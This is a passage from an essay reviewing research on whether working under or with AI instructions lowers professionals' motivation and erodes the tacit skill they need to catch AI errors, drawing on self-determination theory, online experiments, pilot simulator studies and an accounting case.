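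Judy Cameron and David Pierce's 1994 pooled analysis of about 100 experiments found one small negative effect, which occurred when people were promised a tangible reward regardless of how well they did. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) defended this result and said teachers could avoid the harm by rewarding good work. They also thought there were too few sound studies to compare informational with controlling praise, and cited a 1995 meta-analysis that found no significant effect of either.

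Besides objecting to the boring tasks, Deci and colleagues replied that Cameron and Pierce had sometimes measured motivation while the reward was still on offer, and had discarded about 20 percent of the effects as outliers. Deci's group had discarded about 4 percent. Cameron's group responded with another analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, and concluded that rewards are not harmful in general and can raise motivation for uninteresting tasks. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) argued in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the new analysis repeated the earlier errors.

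The two camps agree that praise tends to help, that unexpected rewards do no harm, and that a promised reward for merely taking part reduces the time people later spend on an interesting task. They disagree mainly about rewards for good performance. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all of the experiments tested persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, often with children. This limitation matters more for expert oversight than the disagreement does, because persistence at such tasks is a poor guide to whether a nurse will question an alert.

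### Interest and the quality of work

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) examined whether people with more intrinsic motivation perform better, pooling 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport with more than 212,000 people in total. Intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.35 with the quality of performance and 0.26 with the quantity, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

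Cerasoli and colleagues then combined these figures with earlier results on financial incentives to estimate how strongly intrinsic motivation and incentives each predict performance when the other is held constant. For quality, the weight was 0.35 for intrinsic motivation and 0.06 for incentives. For quantity, it was 0.24 for intrinsic motivation and 0.33 for incentives. Judging whether an alert is right is a matter of quality, which incentives barely predicted once intrinsic motivation was taken into account.

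These are correlations, and Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge that people may enjoy work because they are good at it. The link was also stronger when people rated their own performance (0.37) than when the measure came from another source (0.26). The two predictors together explained only 13 percent of the variation in quality, so skill could account for much of the rest.

Studies of managers and teachers who support autonomy fit the same pattern. Ryan and Deci report that employees whose needs were satisfied at work performed better and felt better. They also cite a study that followed medical students over time. Students with more autonomy-supportive instructors came to care more about the psychological and social side of medicine. This result is useful for oversight because the students were learning a profession full of rules, and their instructors' manner still affected which values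 they made their own.

### Four people who follow instructions

The theory is easier to judge when applied to people who follow instructions without obvious harm. The predictions below are inferences from the theory, and the experiments on rewards did not test them.

When two airliners come too close, a collision-avoidance system may tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots train to obey at once, even if an air traffic controller says otherwise, because the two commands work only as a pair. They have almost no discretion, but they know the reason for the rule and most would probably choose it themselves, so they keep their autonomy. Flying the manoeuvre well also satisfies the need for competence. The theory predicts a prompt, careful response and no loss of interest in flying. But it gives no reason to expect pilots to question the command, because they have internalized a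 rule to obey it. Obeying without question is sensible when pilots have seconds to act, but a nurse who accepted sepsis alerts in the same way would oversee them poorly despite being well motivated.

A surgical checklist makes the team confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, but leaves the operating to the surgeon. Reading it aloud is dull, so how carefully surgeons use it depends on whether they internalize its purpose. A surgeon who has seen a near miss may value the checklist, and a team that welcomes questions from junior members also satisfies the need for relatedness. Under those conditions, the theory predicts that people will actually check the patient's wristband. If managers impose the checklist mainly to pass audits, the theory predicts that people will tick the boxes with little attention, and the completed forms would look the same as those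 filled in carefully.

A musical score prescribes far more than any hospital protocol, down to nearly every note. But the player has usually chosen the music, or at least the profession, and still shapes the phrasing and tone. Every bar also gives the player immediate feedback on their competence. The theory therefore predicts that the player will pay close attention, which gives them a good chance of noticing a misprint. It predicts that they will take less care with the same score if a conductor dictates every detail and threatens them.

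Drivers who use satellite navigation have the most freedom of the four. They choose the destination and can ignore any turn without penalty, so their autonomy is largely intact. Their need for competence at finding the way goes unmet, because arriving shows only that the device worked. Many never enjoyed route-finding, so they have little interest to lose. The theory predicts that they will watch the traffic but pay little attention to the route, because being free to refuse an instruction does little to keep people vigilant if they have no wish to check it. They may therefore go a long way in the wrong direction before they notice.

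### Instructions that support checking

These cases suggest that AI instructions will do less harm to motivation if they come with reasons. Knowing that the protocol exists because sepsis kills quickly helps a nurse endorse it. Knowing what triggered a particular alert, such as a fever and a fast pulse, helps her see whether the alert fits the patient. Beebe complained that she couldn't know why her alert had fired. If the screen had listed the signs behind it, she could have told a physician that leukaemia might explain them. The pilot's case suggests that the hospital also has to explain why it wants nurses to check alerts, not only why it wants them to respond.

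The freedom to refuse an instruction should matter too, since having a choice tends to raise intrinsic motivation. But a formal right to refuse may not be enough if using it damages a working relationship. Ryan and Deci warn about situations that set one need against another, as when a child has to give up autonomy to feel loved. Adam Hart faced a milder version of this conflict in Henderson, where acting on his own judgment meant defying the charge nurse. Trials are needed to test whether override rights improve decisions as well as motivation.

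People need feedback to feel competent. A nurse who overrides an alert, or follows one she doubts, should find out what the blood test showed. The experiments on praise and rewards suggest giving her this result as information rather than as a ranking against her colleagues. *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (Schulz and Speck, 2026) adds that AI may weaken people's sense of competence when they feel it replaces their abilities rather than extending them.

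Experts who tried overseeing an AI asked for similar things. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which twelve people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to check where they knew the AI was weak, or to settle borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. The participants were reviewing an AI's work, not following its instructions, and their preferences don't show which design would catch more errors.

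### Whether the theory can fail

Critics can object that self-determination theory fits any result after the fact. If nurses lose interest under a protocol, they must have experienced it as controlling, and if they don't, they must have internalized it. Deci and Ryan are open to this objection because they classify an event as controlling partly by its effect on intrinsic motivation. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), make a related complaint about rewards for high-quality work. Such rewards are supposed to reduce autonomy and increase felt competence, but the theory doesn't predict which effect will be stronger. They also ask why people who resent being controlled should lose interest in the task, when they could instead get angry at whoever controls them. An angry nurse might check the alerts more closely, hoping to prove them wrong.

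The theory has also grown well beyond its origins as a narrow theory of intrinsic motivation (Ryan and Deci, 2019), and each added type of motivation gives its defenders another way to explain results that seem to contradict it.

The objection is a fair warning against explaining individual cases in hindsight, including the four above, but it is too strong when applied to the theory as a whole. In the praise experiments, researchers decided beforehand which wording was controlling, and the results could have contradicted the theory. Researchers can also measure autonomy separately from its supposed effects, often with only a few questions, as Bradshaw and Ryan note.

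A hospital trial could test the theory in the same way. All wards would use the same sepsis alerts, showing the same clinical details, and the same rule about who may approve an override. In a random half of the wards, managers would explain why the protocol exists and why they rely on nurses to question it, and would report test results as information. In the other half, managers would require compliance and report the same results as a score. After a few weeks, researchers would ask the nurses how far they endorsed the way they worked. Later, in an unannounced simulation, they would count how often the nurses examined the patient before acting on a false alert. The theory predicts that nurses in the first group will endorse their way of working more and, because of that, check more often. If they felt clearly more autonomous but checked no more often, the theory would have failed on the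 point that matters for oversight.

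## Does working under or with AI lower motivation?

Published experiments on AI and motivation are much simpler than such a hospital trial. Most last less than an hour and use participants recruited online. The AI usually assists or evaluates people and rarely tells them what to do, so the experiments only indirectly test the second premise, that losing discretion lowers intrinsic motivation.

### Working alone after AI help

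In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Suqing Wu and colleagues described four experiments with more than 3,500 people. The AI helped with short office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Braun (2025) explains in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that some participants used ChatGPT on a first task and then did a second without it, while others did both alone. In their own summary, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, the researchers report that when people switched from ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent. Both measures stayed fairly steady among people who never had help.

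These results support the erosion argument less than they seem to, because the participants' motivation didn't follow their sense of control. They felt less in control while working with ChatGPT. When they went back to working alone, their sense of control recovered, but they reported less motivation. If a lack of control had caused the drop, motivation should have recovered too. Wu and colleagues think that ChatGPT took over the most demanding and stimulating part of the first task, so working alone felt dull by contrast. A nurse might feel the same when the sepsis software is down and she has to watch for signs of infection herself, but that wouldn't show how she feels while following alerts.

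Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured what people did instead of asking how they felt. They recruited 1,222 adults through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. Here too, the AI assisted people rather than giving them instructions. In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The control group worked alone throughout. Pay didn't depend on the answers and mistakes carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

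The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the average share of the last three problems that people solved or skipped.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
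| Fractions, second (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a selection problem. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with GPT-5 could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions, who would have solved fewer problems and skipped more even if they had never used AI.

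In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before any help and dropped those who got none right. Both groups then lost about 12 percent of their members. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3 and was not significant (p = 0.24, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time). This experiment, the better of the two on fractions, is evidence that AI help hurt later performance, but it doesn't establish that people became less persistent.

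Liu and colleagues suspect that the average hides differences in how people used the AI. About 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 5 percent for those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use GPT-5, so these groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who said they never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group, although neither group had received any help. The two groups had scored similarly on the three easy problems, so those problems evidently didn't reveal some difference between them.

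The reading experiment provides stronger evidence on persistence, because it also tested people before they got help and the gap in skipping was significant. But people may have skipped questions because they were out of practice and doubted they could answer them, so skipping doesn't separate low motivation from low confidence.

Skilled workers may react differently. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without a chatbot. The chatbot did the routine part of the work and filtered out uninterested customers, so it both assisted the agents and influenced which cases they got. The less skilled agents were left with harder customers and described stress and lower morale. The more skilled agents described more motivation, freedom and satisfaction.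 This fits self-determination theory, since harder cases should satisfy the need for competence only in people who can handle them. The experiment included only 40 agents, but they were doing their normal job.

### AI as the evaluator

Workers lose less discretion when an AI evaluates them than when it instructs them, but they may still try less hard. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 Americans on Prolific who agreed to spend a few minutes writing a fundraising message for a food bank. The researchers told some participants that a group of people would judge the message and others that an AI would. Some could also earn a bonus for a good message. The researchers secretly timed the writing to measure how much effort people made without being asked.

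On average, people wrote for about five minutes, and AI evaluation made little difference. It reduced writing time by 7 seconds without a bonus, which was not statistically significant, and by 23 seconds with one, which was borderline. But the researchers had also planned in advance to compare people by how much they cared about food shortages. AI evaluation reduced writing time among those who cared less by 36 seconds without a bonus and 40 seconds with one, or 12 to 14 percent. It had no detectable effect on those who cared more.

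In Herz and Zihlmann's lacrosse task, by contrast, control harmed the more motivated workers most. But they measured motivation by how long people spent on the task, whereas Abel and colleagues asked people how much they valued the purpose of their task. Ryan and Deci would call valuing a task's purpose identified regulation. If it protects people from discouragement, nurses who care about their patients may also stay motivated under AI evaluation.

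The bonus made people write for longer whether an AI or a human judged them, but it did not close the gap between AI and human evaluation among those who cared less. These volunteers may have been partly right to hold back, since there is less point in writing well for a poor judge. Participants rated the AI as less fair and less transparent than human judges, and above all as worse at recognising a good message. That last doubt accounted for about a quarter of the lost effort. Telling some volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages changed their beliefs about its criteria but didn't make them try harder.

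A week later, participants learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and the researchers invited them to write a slogan for no extra pay. Among people who had not been offered a bonus the first time, those who got bad news from the AI spent 20 percent less time on the slogan than those who got it from human judges. There was no significant difference after good news. This is some evidence that the effect can outlast a single session.

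AI management may also affect how people treat their colleagues. Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, report five studies with 3,153 people on *prosocial motivation*, the desire to help others. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), the researchers' own account, describes a field experiment with about 1,000 online gig workers who wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. Either an algorithm or a person guided and evaluated each worker. Both groups wrote equally good slogans, but when the researchers asked for tips to pass on to other slogan writers, workers under the algorithm gave about 20 percent less advice, and it was of lower quality.

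This experiment comes closer to AI direction than the others because the algorithm both guided and judged the work, but we can't tell which function caused the harm. In another study, people read about a workplace where a manager either did or did not use an algorithm. Using the algorithm to evaluate workers lowered prosocial motivation, but using it to plan their work did not. Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people under algorithmic management start to see others more as objects.

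Oversight often depends on help that nobody requested, as when a physician overheard Adam Hart's argument in Henderson and got involved. If algorithmic management makes nurses less willing to get involved in one another's cases, a hospital could catch fewer wrong alerts even if each nurse does her own work as well as before. But the experiment measured tips about slogans, and people may be much more willing to speak up when a patient is in danger.

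### Experiments that found no loss

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, also tested AI evaluation but found no effect on motivation. They paid 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to fill in a 100-question personality test, which took about 15 minutes. Either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether each person had taken the test seriously, and a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. About 64 percent of each group took it seriously. The groups did not differ significantly in reported effort, enjoyment, nervousness or autonomy.

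The next day, 363 of them came back for the verdict, which was deliberately wrong for half. Serious workers who lost the bonus thought this unfair, but no more unfair when an algorithm had judged them than when a researcher had.

People who only imagine an AI manager are more hostile. In a survey of 488 people in the United Kingdom by the same researchers, 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Dong and colleagues argue that people overestimate how bad such a change would feel and underestimate how well they would adapt. They add that workers who already have AI managers may exaggerate their satisfaction in interviews if they fear for their jobs. Because imagined reactions may be misleading, there is reason to give Granulo and colleagues' field experiment more weight than their study of imagined workplaces.

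The null result has limits too. Few people care much about filling in a personality test, so the workers probably had little intrinsic motivation to lose. They also rated their motivation before they heard the verdict. The average could also hide a split like the one Abel and colleagues found among their unpaid volunteers, who as a whole showed no significant loss either.

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) chose a task that people knew and had opinions about. They built a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things, and hired 382 players for sessions of about 40 minutes. In each of three ten-minute rounds, the players tried to make an iron pickaxe by whatever method they liked. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced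 and paid them 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. The AI managers evaluated the players and set their pay, but did not instruct them.

The four kinds of manager were a skilled human player, a human who received an AI's recommendation, that same AI acting alone, and a different AI that had learned from other people's ratings of gameplay videos. The first AI followed rules about how quickly people progressed towards the pickaxe.

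| Manager | Average pay per round | Rounds rated "advanced" | Motivation compared with the human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | – |
| Human with AI recommendation | 26 cents | 31% | no significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | 1% | no significant difference |
| AI that learned from ratings | 11 cents | 1% | lower |

Workers under the rule-based AI were paid about 40 percent less than those under the human manager, with no detectable loss of motivation. Dong and colleagues explain this by how fair workers thought their ratings were. Under a human manager, workers thought a rating was unfair if it was lower than they would have rated their own skill. This link was much weaker under the rule-based AI, so workers minded disappointing ratings less. They minded again when a human delivered ratings that the same AI had influenced. The other AI cut pay by about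 60 percent, and workers under it felt less fairly treated and lost motivation.

The two AIs' effects on motivation were not clearly different. The estimated effect was −0.07 for the rule-based AI (95 percent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 for the other (−0.26 to −0.01). These intervals overlap substantially, and the milder, rule-based AI may also have caused a small loss. The two systems also judged people in different ways, so the size of the pay cut may not explain any difference in motivation.

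### Workers who do not object

Dong and colleagues find their result worrying. They warn of "silent exploitation", in which workers accept low ratings and low pay because software seems objective and nobody appears to have slighted them. The slider experiment by Dorner and Fellner-Röhling fits with their result, since only control by a person lowered reported motivation. Together these results count against a simple version of the second premise, that any control by software discourages people.

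These findings are less reassuring about oversight. An overseer has to object when the AI is wrong, and annoyance is one reason people object. Melissa Beebe's distress over the blood draw at least led her to complain publicly. A nurse who accepts a doubtful alert as calmly as the Minecraft players accepted their ratings might like her job and still let the mistake pass. Motivation surveys would then show a satisfied workforce, and the hospital wouldn't know that its nurses had stopped questioning the software's alerts.

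The experiment did not test this directly. Workers had no way to appeal, and the researchers prevented them from talking to their managers or to each other. Accepting a low rating of one's own work is also different from accepting a wrong instruction about a patient. A nurse who doesn't feel insulted by an alert may even judge it more fairly. Researchers could test this by giving workers an appeal button, having human and AI managers make the same obvious mistakes, and comparing how often workers appeal.

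Workers who use such systems for longer seem to want a way to challenge them. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management who had used a workplace AI for at least three months. Five of them worked with systems that assigned shifts, directed work or made recommendations that became the expected course of action. In these jobs, workers needed ways to inspect, contest and discuss the system's patterns over time. The AI had also replaced some of the contact with other people that workers had relied on to negotiate their work. So workers may stay silent because they no longer have anyone to argue with, rather than because they think a decision is fair.

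### What software engineers report

Many experienced software engineers now work with AI every day, and several 2026 studies asked them about it. The results are self-reports without a comparison group, so they can't show that AI caused the feelings the engineers described. The engineers also mostly instruct the AI and check its output rather than work under its direction.

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 volunteers at a Danish software company about a year after it began to introduce AI tools. Half of them had worked in the industry for at least 20 years. The company encouraged the tools but did not require them. It also asked staff to rate their own use of AI on a five-level scale and wanted them to reach the upper levels. Few of the volunteers opposed the technology, but they described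 five kinds of problem: anxiety about being accountable for the AI's work, a disrupted sense of themselves as craftspeople, less meaning and satisfaction, a heavier mental workload, and distress about an uncertain future. This suggests that experts can lose some satisfaction in their work even when they are free to refuse the AI, although this company did put pressure on them to use it.

Some engineers say they enjoy their work less with AI, even when it increases their output. In *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a developer named Beck acknowledges that more gets done but feels that something real has gone. Another, Adams, misses being immersed in a problem and compares working with AI agents to air-traffic control because of the constant interruptions. Others welcome the change. One respondent to the survey in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) has written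 code for almost 30 years and never wants to write another line.

Another respondent to that survey comes closest to the concern about oversight. This developer likes being the one who makes the software and remains responsible for it, but has to summon the motivation to read and judge what the agent wrote. One comment can't show how common this is, but it does show that the work people enjoyed may differ from the work oversight requires, so someone can care about software and still find it a chore to check an AI's code.

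Loss of motivation and loss of understanding may also reinforce each other. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 senior software engineering students through a semester-long team project in which instructors encouraged AI use. Some students let the AI make more and more decisions until they couldn't understand their own program, which made them depend on the AI even more. These students reported shame, frustration and disconnection from their work. Cassee and colleagues think these feelings gave them even less reason to stop relying on the AI. They suggest that deadlines outside the students' control undermined their sense of autonomy, and that working beside an AI that seemed to know more undermined their sense of competence.

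Other students kept their judgment or recovered it. They learned more about the technologies involved, had the AI work in small steps that they could test, and edited its plans before it wrote any code. Some said relaxed deadlines and a class on working with AI had helped. The students were still learning their profession, so their experience is a better guide to junior developers than to veterans. Still, it is evidence that the decline can reverse within a few months.

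### AI instructions over months

The erosion argument is about experienced professionals who take instructions from an AI for months, and almost no experiment has tested that situation. Lee and colleagues interviewed people on a similar subject, but all six doctors they interviewed used AI as an assistant and kept the final decision. The interviewees whose work was directed by AI included two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director and a supply chain analyst.

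More time could change the results in either direction. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and do not know whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over years of daily use. Nurses might resent a new sepsis protocol at first and later stop noticing it, or accept it at first and lose patience after repeated false alarms. Older research on automated monitoring has not settled the matter. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three recent meta-analyses that found more stress under such monitoring but no consistent gain in performance, and they note that the field lacks studies that follow workers over time.

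Experts have professional pride at stake and years of practice to compare with the AI's judgment, unlike a Prolific participant who writes one fundraising message. An instruction that they think is wrong may therefore discourage them more. But they also have stronger reasons to keep caring about the result, as the committed volunteers did in Abel and colleagues' experiment. The existing experiments don't show which of these would matter more to a nurse in her third year of following alerts.

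## Tacit skill and the practice that maintains it

A nurse can stay motivated through years of following sepsis alerts and still get worse at telling when an alert is wrong. The third premise of the erosion argument is that following instructions displaces the practice that maintains tacit skill. Most of the evidence for this premise predates modern AI and comes from ordinary automation in cockpits, control rooms and offices.

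### How experts come to see what matters

The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, observed that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend in a crowd but couldn't describe the face well enough for a stranger to do the same. Tacit skill is know-how that people can't fully put into words, and it comes mostly from practice with feedback. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gives the example of a novice chef who has memorised a difficult recipe but can't yet cook it well under time pressure.

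*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) summarises Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's model of how people progress from following rules to acting skilfully. A novice nurse works through a checklist and compares vital signs with fixed thresholds. With exposure, learners begin to recognise patterns that the checklist leaves out. Competent performers choose a plan, which determines what they attend to and what they ignore. Proficient performers recognise the right plan intuitively but still think about how to carry it out. Experts in a familiar situation act without deliberating. An experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it, and senses that something has started to go wrong.

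Critics think the model gives too little weight to deliberate thinking. The psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that experts rely on stored patterns and also search ahead through possible moves, as chess players do. Researchers in the tradition of Anders Ericsson stress effortful training on specific weaknesses. Rousse and Scapini defend the model. The dispute makes little difference to the third premise, because on all these accounts experts learn to recognise what matters by working through many cases. If Ericsson's followers are right, just being on the ward while software makes the decisions would maintain even less skill than the model implies.

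In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that overseers need judgment that nobody can write down as rules, since developers would probably have built anything they could write down into the software. This argument is slightly too simple, because machine learning also picks up patterns that nobody wrote down, so a skill can be tacit and still be within an AI's reach. Sometimes a person's advantage is just being in the room, as when Adam Hart saw a patient's dialysis catheter.

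### Losing a skill and other ways to lack it

A nurse who fails to catch a false sepsis alert may have lost the ability to recognise sepsis on her own, which is called *deskilling*. But if she trained with alerts from her first day, she may never have learned to, and in that case a refresher course won't help. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this failure to learn "upskilling inhibition" and treat it as a separate danger, mainly for trainees.

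A nurse may also be competent but unfamiliar with the patient's current condition. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning lacks that feel, however skilled they are. Similarly, a nurse called to an unfamiliar bedside needs time to look around rather than more training.

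Knowing the AI's typical errors is yet another skill. A nurse might learn that the program often misjudges patients with leukaemia, and so get better at catching its mistakes even while her own ability to diagnose sepsis declines. That decline would not weaken her oversight, at least for the kinds of error she had seen before.

### How skills fade with disuse

A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, like other early reviews, linked longer gaps in using a skill to greater loss, but it drew on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the gain in speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore work at close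 to their old pace while making more mistakes, and look more competent than they are.

Thinking skills seem to fade faster than manual ones. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the dials and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis, also found more decay in more cognitively demanding tasks.

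One likely reason is that pilots get feedback as they steer. When the aircraft drifts, the pilot corrects it, and after enough repetitions the correction takes no thought. Nothing similar prompts a pilot to remember the next step of a procedure. Bainbridge adds that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which is why a subject last studied for a school exam is hard to recall.

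Judging whether an alert is right is mostly a thinking skill, so it should be among the skills that fade faster. But the decay figures describe people who stopped performing a task altogether, whereas a nurse who follows alerts still sees patients every day. We therefore can't use those figures to estimate how fast her judgment would fade.

### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge observes that designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the automation and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at the controls and knowledge of the process. Both need regular use, but an operator whose plant runs itself hardly uses either. Automation also tends to fail when something unusual has happened, so taking over demands more skill than average from an operator who is out of practice. Because more reliable automation gives operators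 less practice, Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Watching the automation is hard too. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

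"Ironies of Automation" is mostly about people who monitor machines, but it also considers computers that tell operators what to do. Bainbridge writes that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply the intelligence. Hospitals do much the same when they make nurses follow sepsis alerts and then rely on their judgment.

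The argument assumes that supervising a system gives people little practice, but Bainbridge allows for exceptions. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience in thinking about the process. A sepsis program that often raises false alarms could also keep nurses in practice, if they investigate the alarms instead of just carrying out the protocol. Some operators also protect their own skills. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

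### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make) switched off. The pilots still handled the aircraft reasonably well without either.

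Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the route, and had the pilots use older radio equipment. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen could still tune the radio correctly, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, a task Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

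The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned about them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
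| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

This is better news for oversight than the navigation results. Nearly every pilot noticed each fault without an alarm, but many didn't follow up by comparing their instrument with a working one or finding the cause before the aircraft went astray. The researchers counted a cross-check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned their head, so they may have missed some quick glances. An overseer who senses that something is wrong but doesn't investigate won't prevent much harm.

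Casner and colleagues think pilots can preserve their thinking skills by following the flight in their heads while the computer navigates. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But in a group of 16, this could simply mean that some people are both less attentive and worse at navigating. All of the pilots remembered considerable early training in radio navigation, so they had probably lost a skill, but the study couldn't measure how much because nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation.

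Two German studies suggest that manual skill suffers as well. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues disabled the autopilot during a simulated approach to Munich and had the crew land by hand. The 27 long-haul captains had over four times as many flying hours as the 30 short-haul first officers, but had made only 3.4 landings in the past month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within for their licence. The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice was not the only possible cause.

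Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. These findings are compatible with Casner and colleagues' results from 747 pilots, because that study counted only large errors. They are also evidence against relying on veterans to stay sharp, since thousands of hours of past flying didn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

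However, long-haul pilots make fewer landings of any kind, so automation is only one reason for their lack of practice. The evidence on automation itself is mixed. *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006) tested 110 experienced pilots and found that those more inclined to use automated modes flew less well manually and cross-checked their instruments less effectively. *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots* (Puentes) compared incident reports from traditional and highly automated aircraft and found no significant difference. Pilots file those reports voluntarily, so the reports are a rough measure of skill.

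### Accountants whose software disappeared

Companies seldom remove software that works, so researchers rarely see what people can do without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case at a Finnish firm that did accounting for other companies. The firm had used a program that calculated how much value its clients' fixed assets, such as machinery, lost each year. The Finnish rules for this calculation differ between accounts and tax returns, which makes the work notoriously complex. In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that left most of these calculations to the staff.

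The accountants couldn't say which features the new system would need, because they didn't know everything the old program had been doing. Months later they found that their balance sheets didn't match. The old program had been allocating certain differences between the two sets of figures, and nobody had realised that they now had to do this by hand. The software had led one accountant to forget how to do the work, and it had kept a colleague, who started only after the program arrived, from learning it.

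*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a fuller account by the same group, reports that the program was used for seven years, whereas the earlier paper gives more than a decade. It also describes how checking lapsed. One accountant recalled checking the program's results only roughly and mostly trusting that they were correct. This case is closer to oversight than the pilots' flying is, because checking the results was always part of the job.

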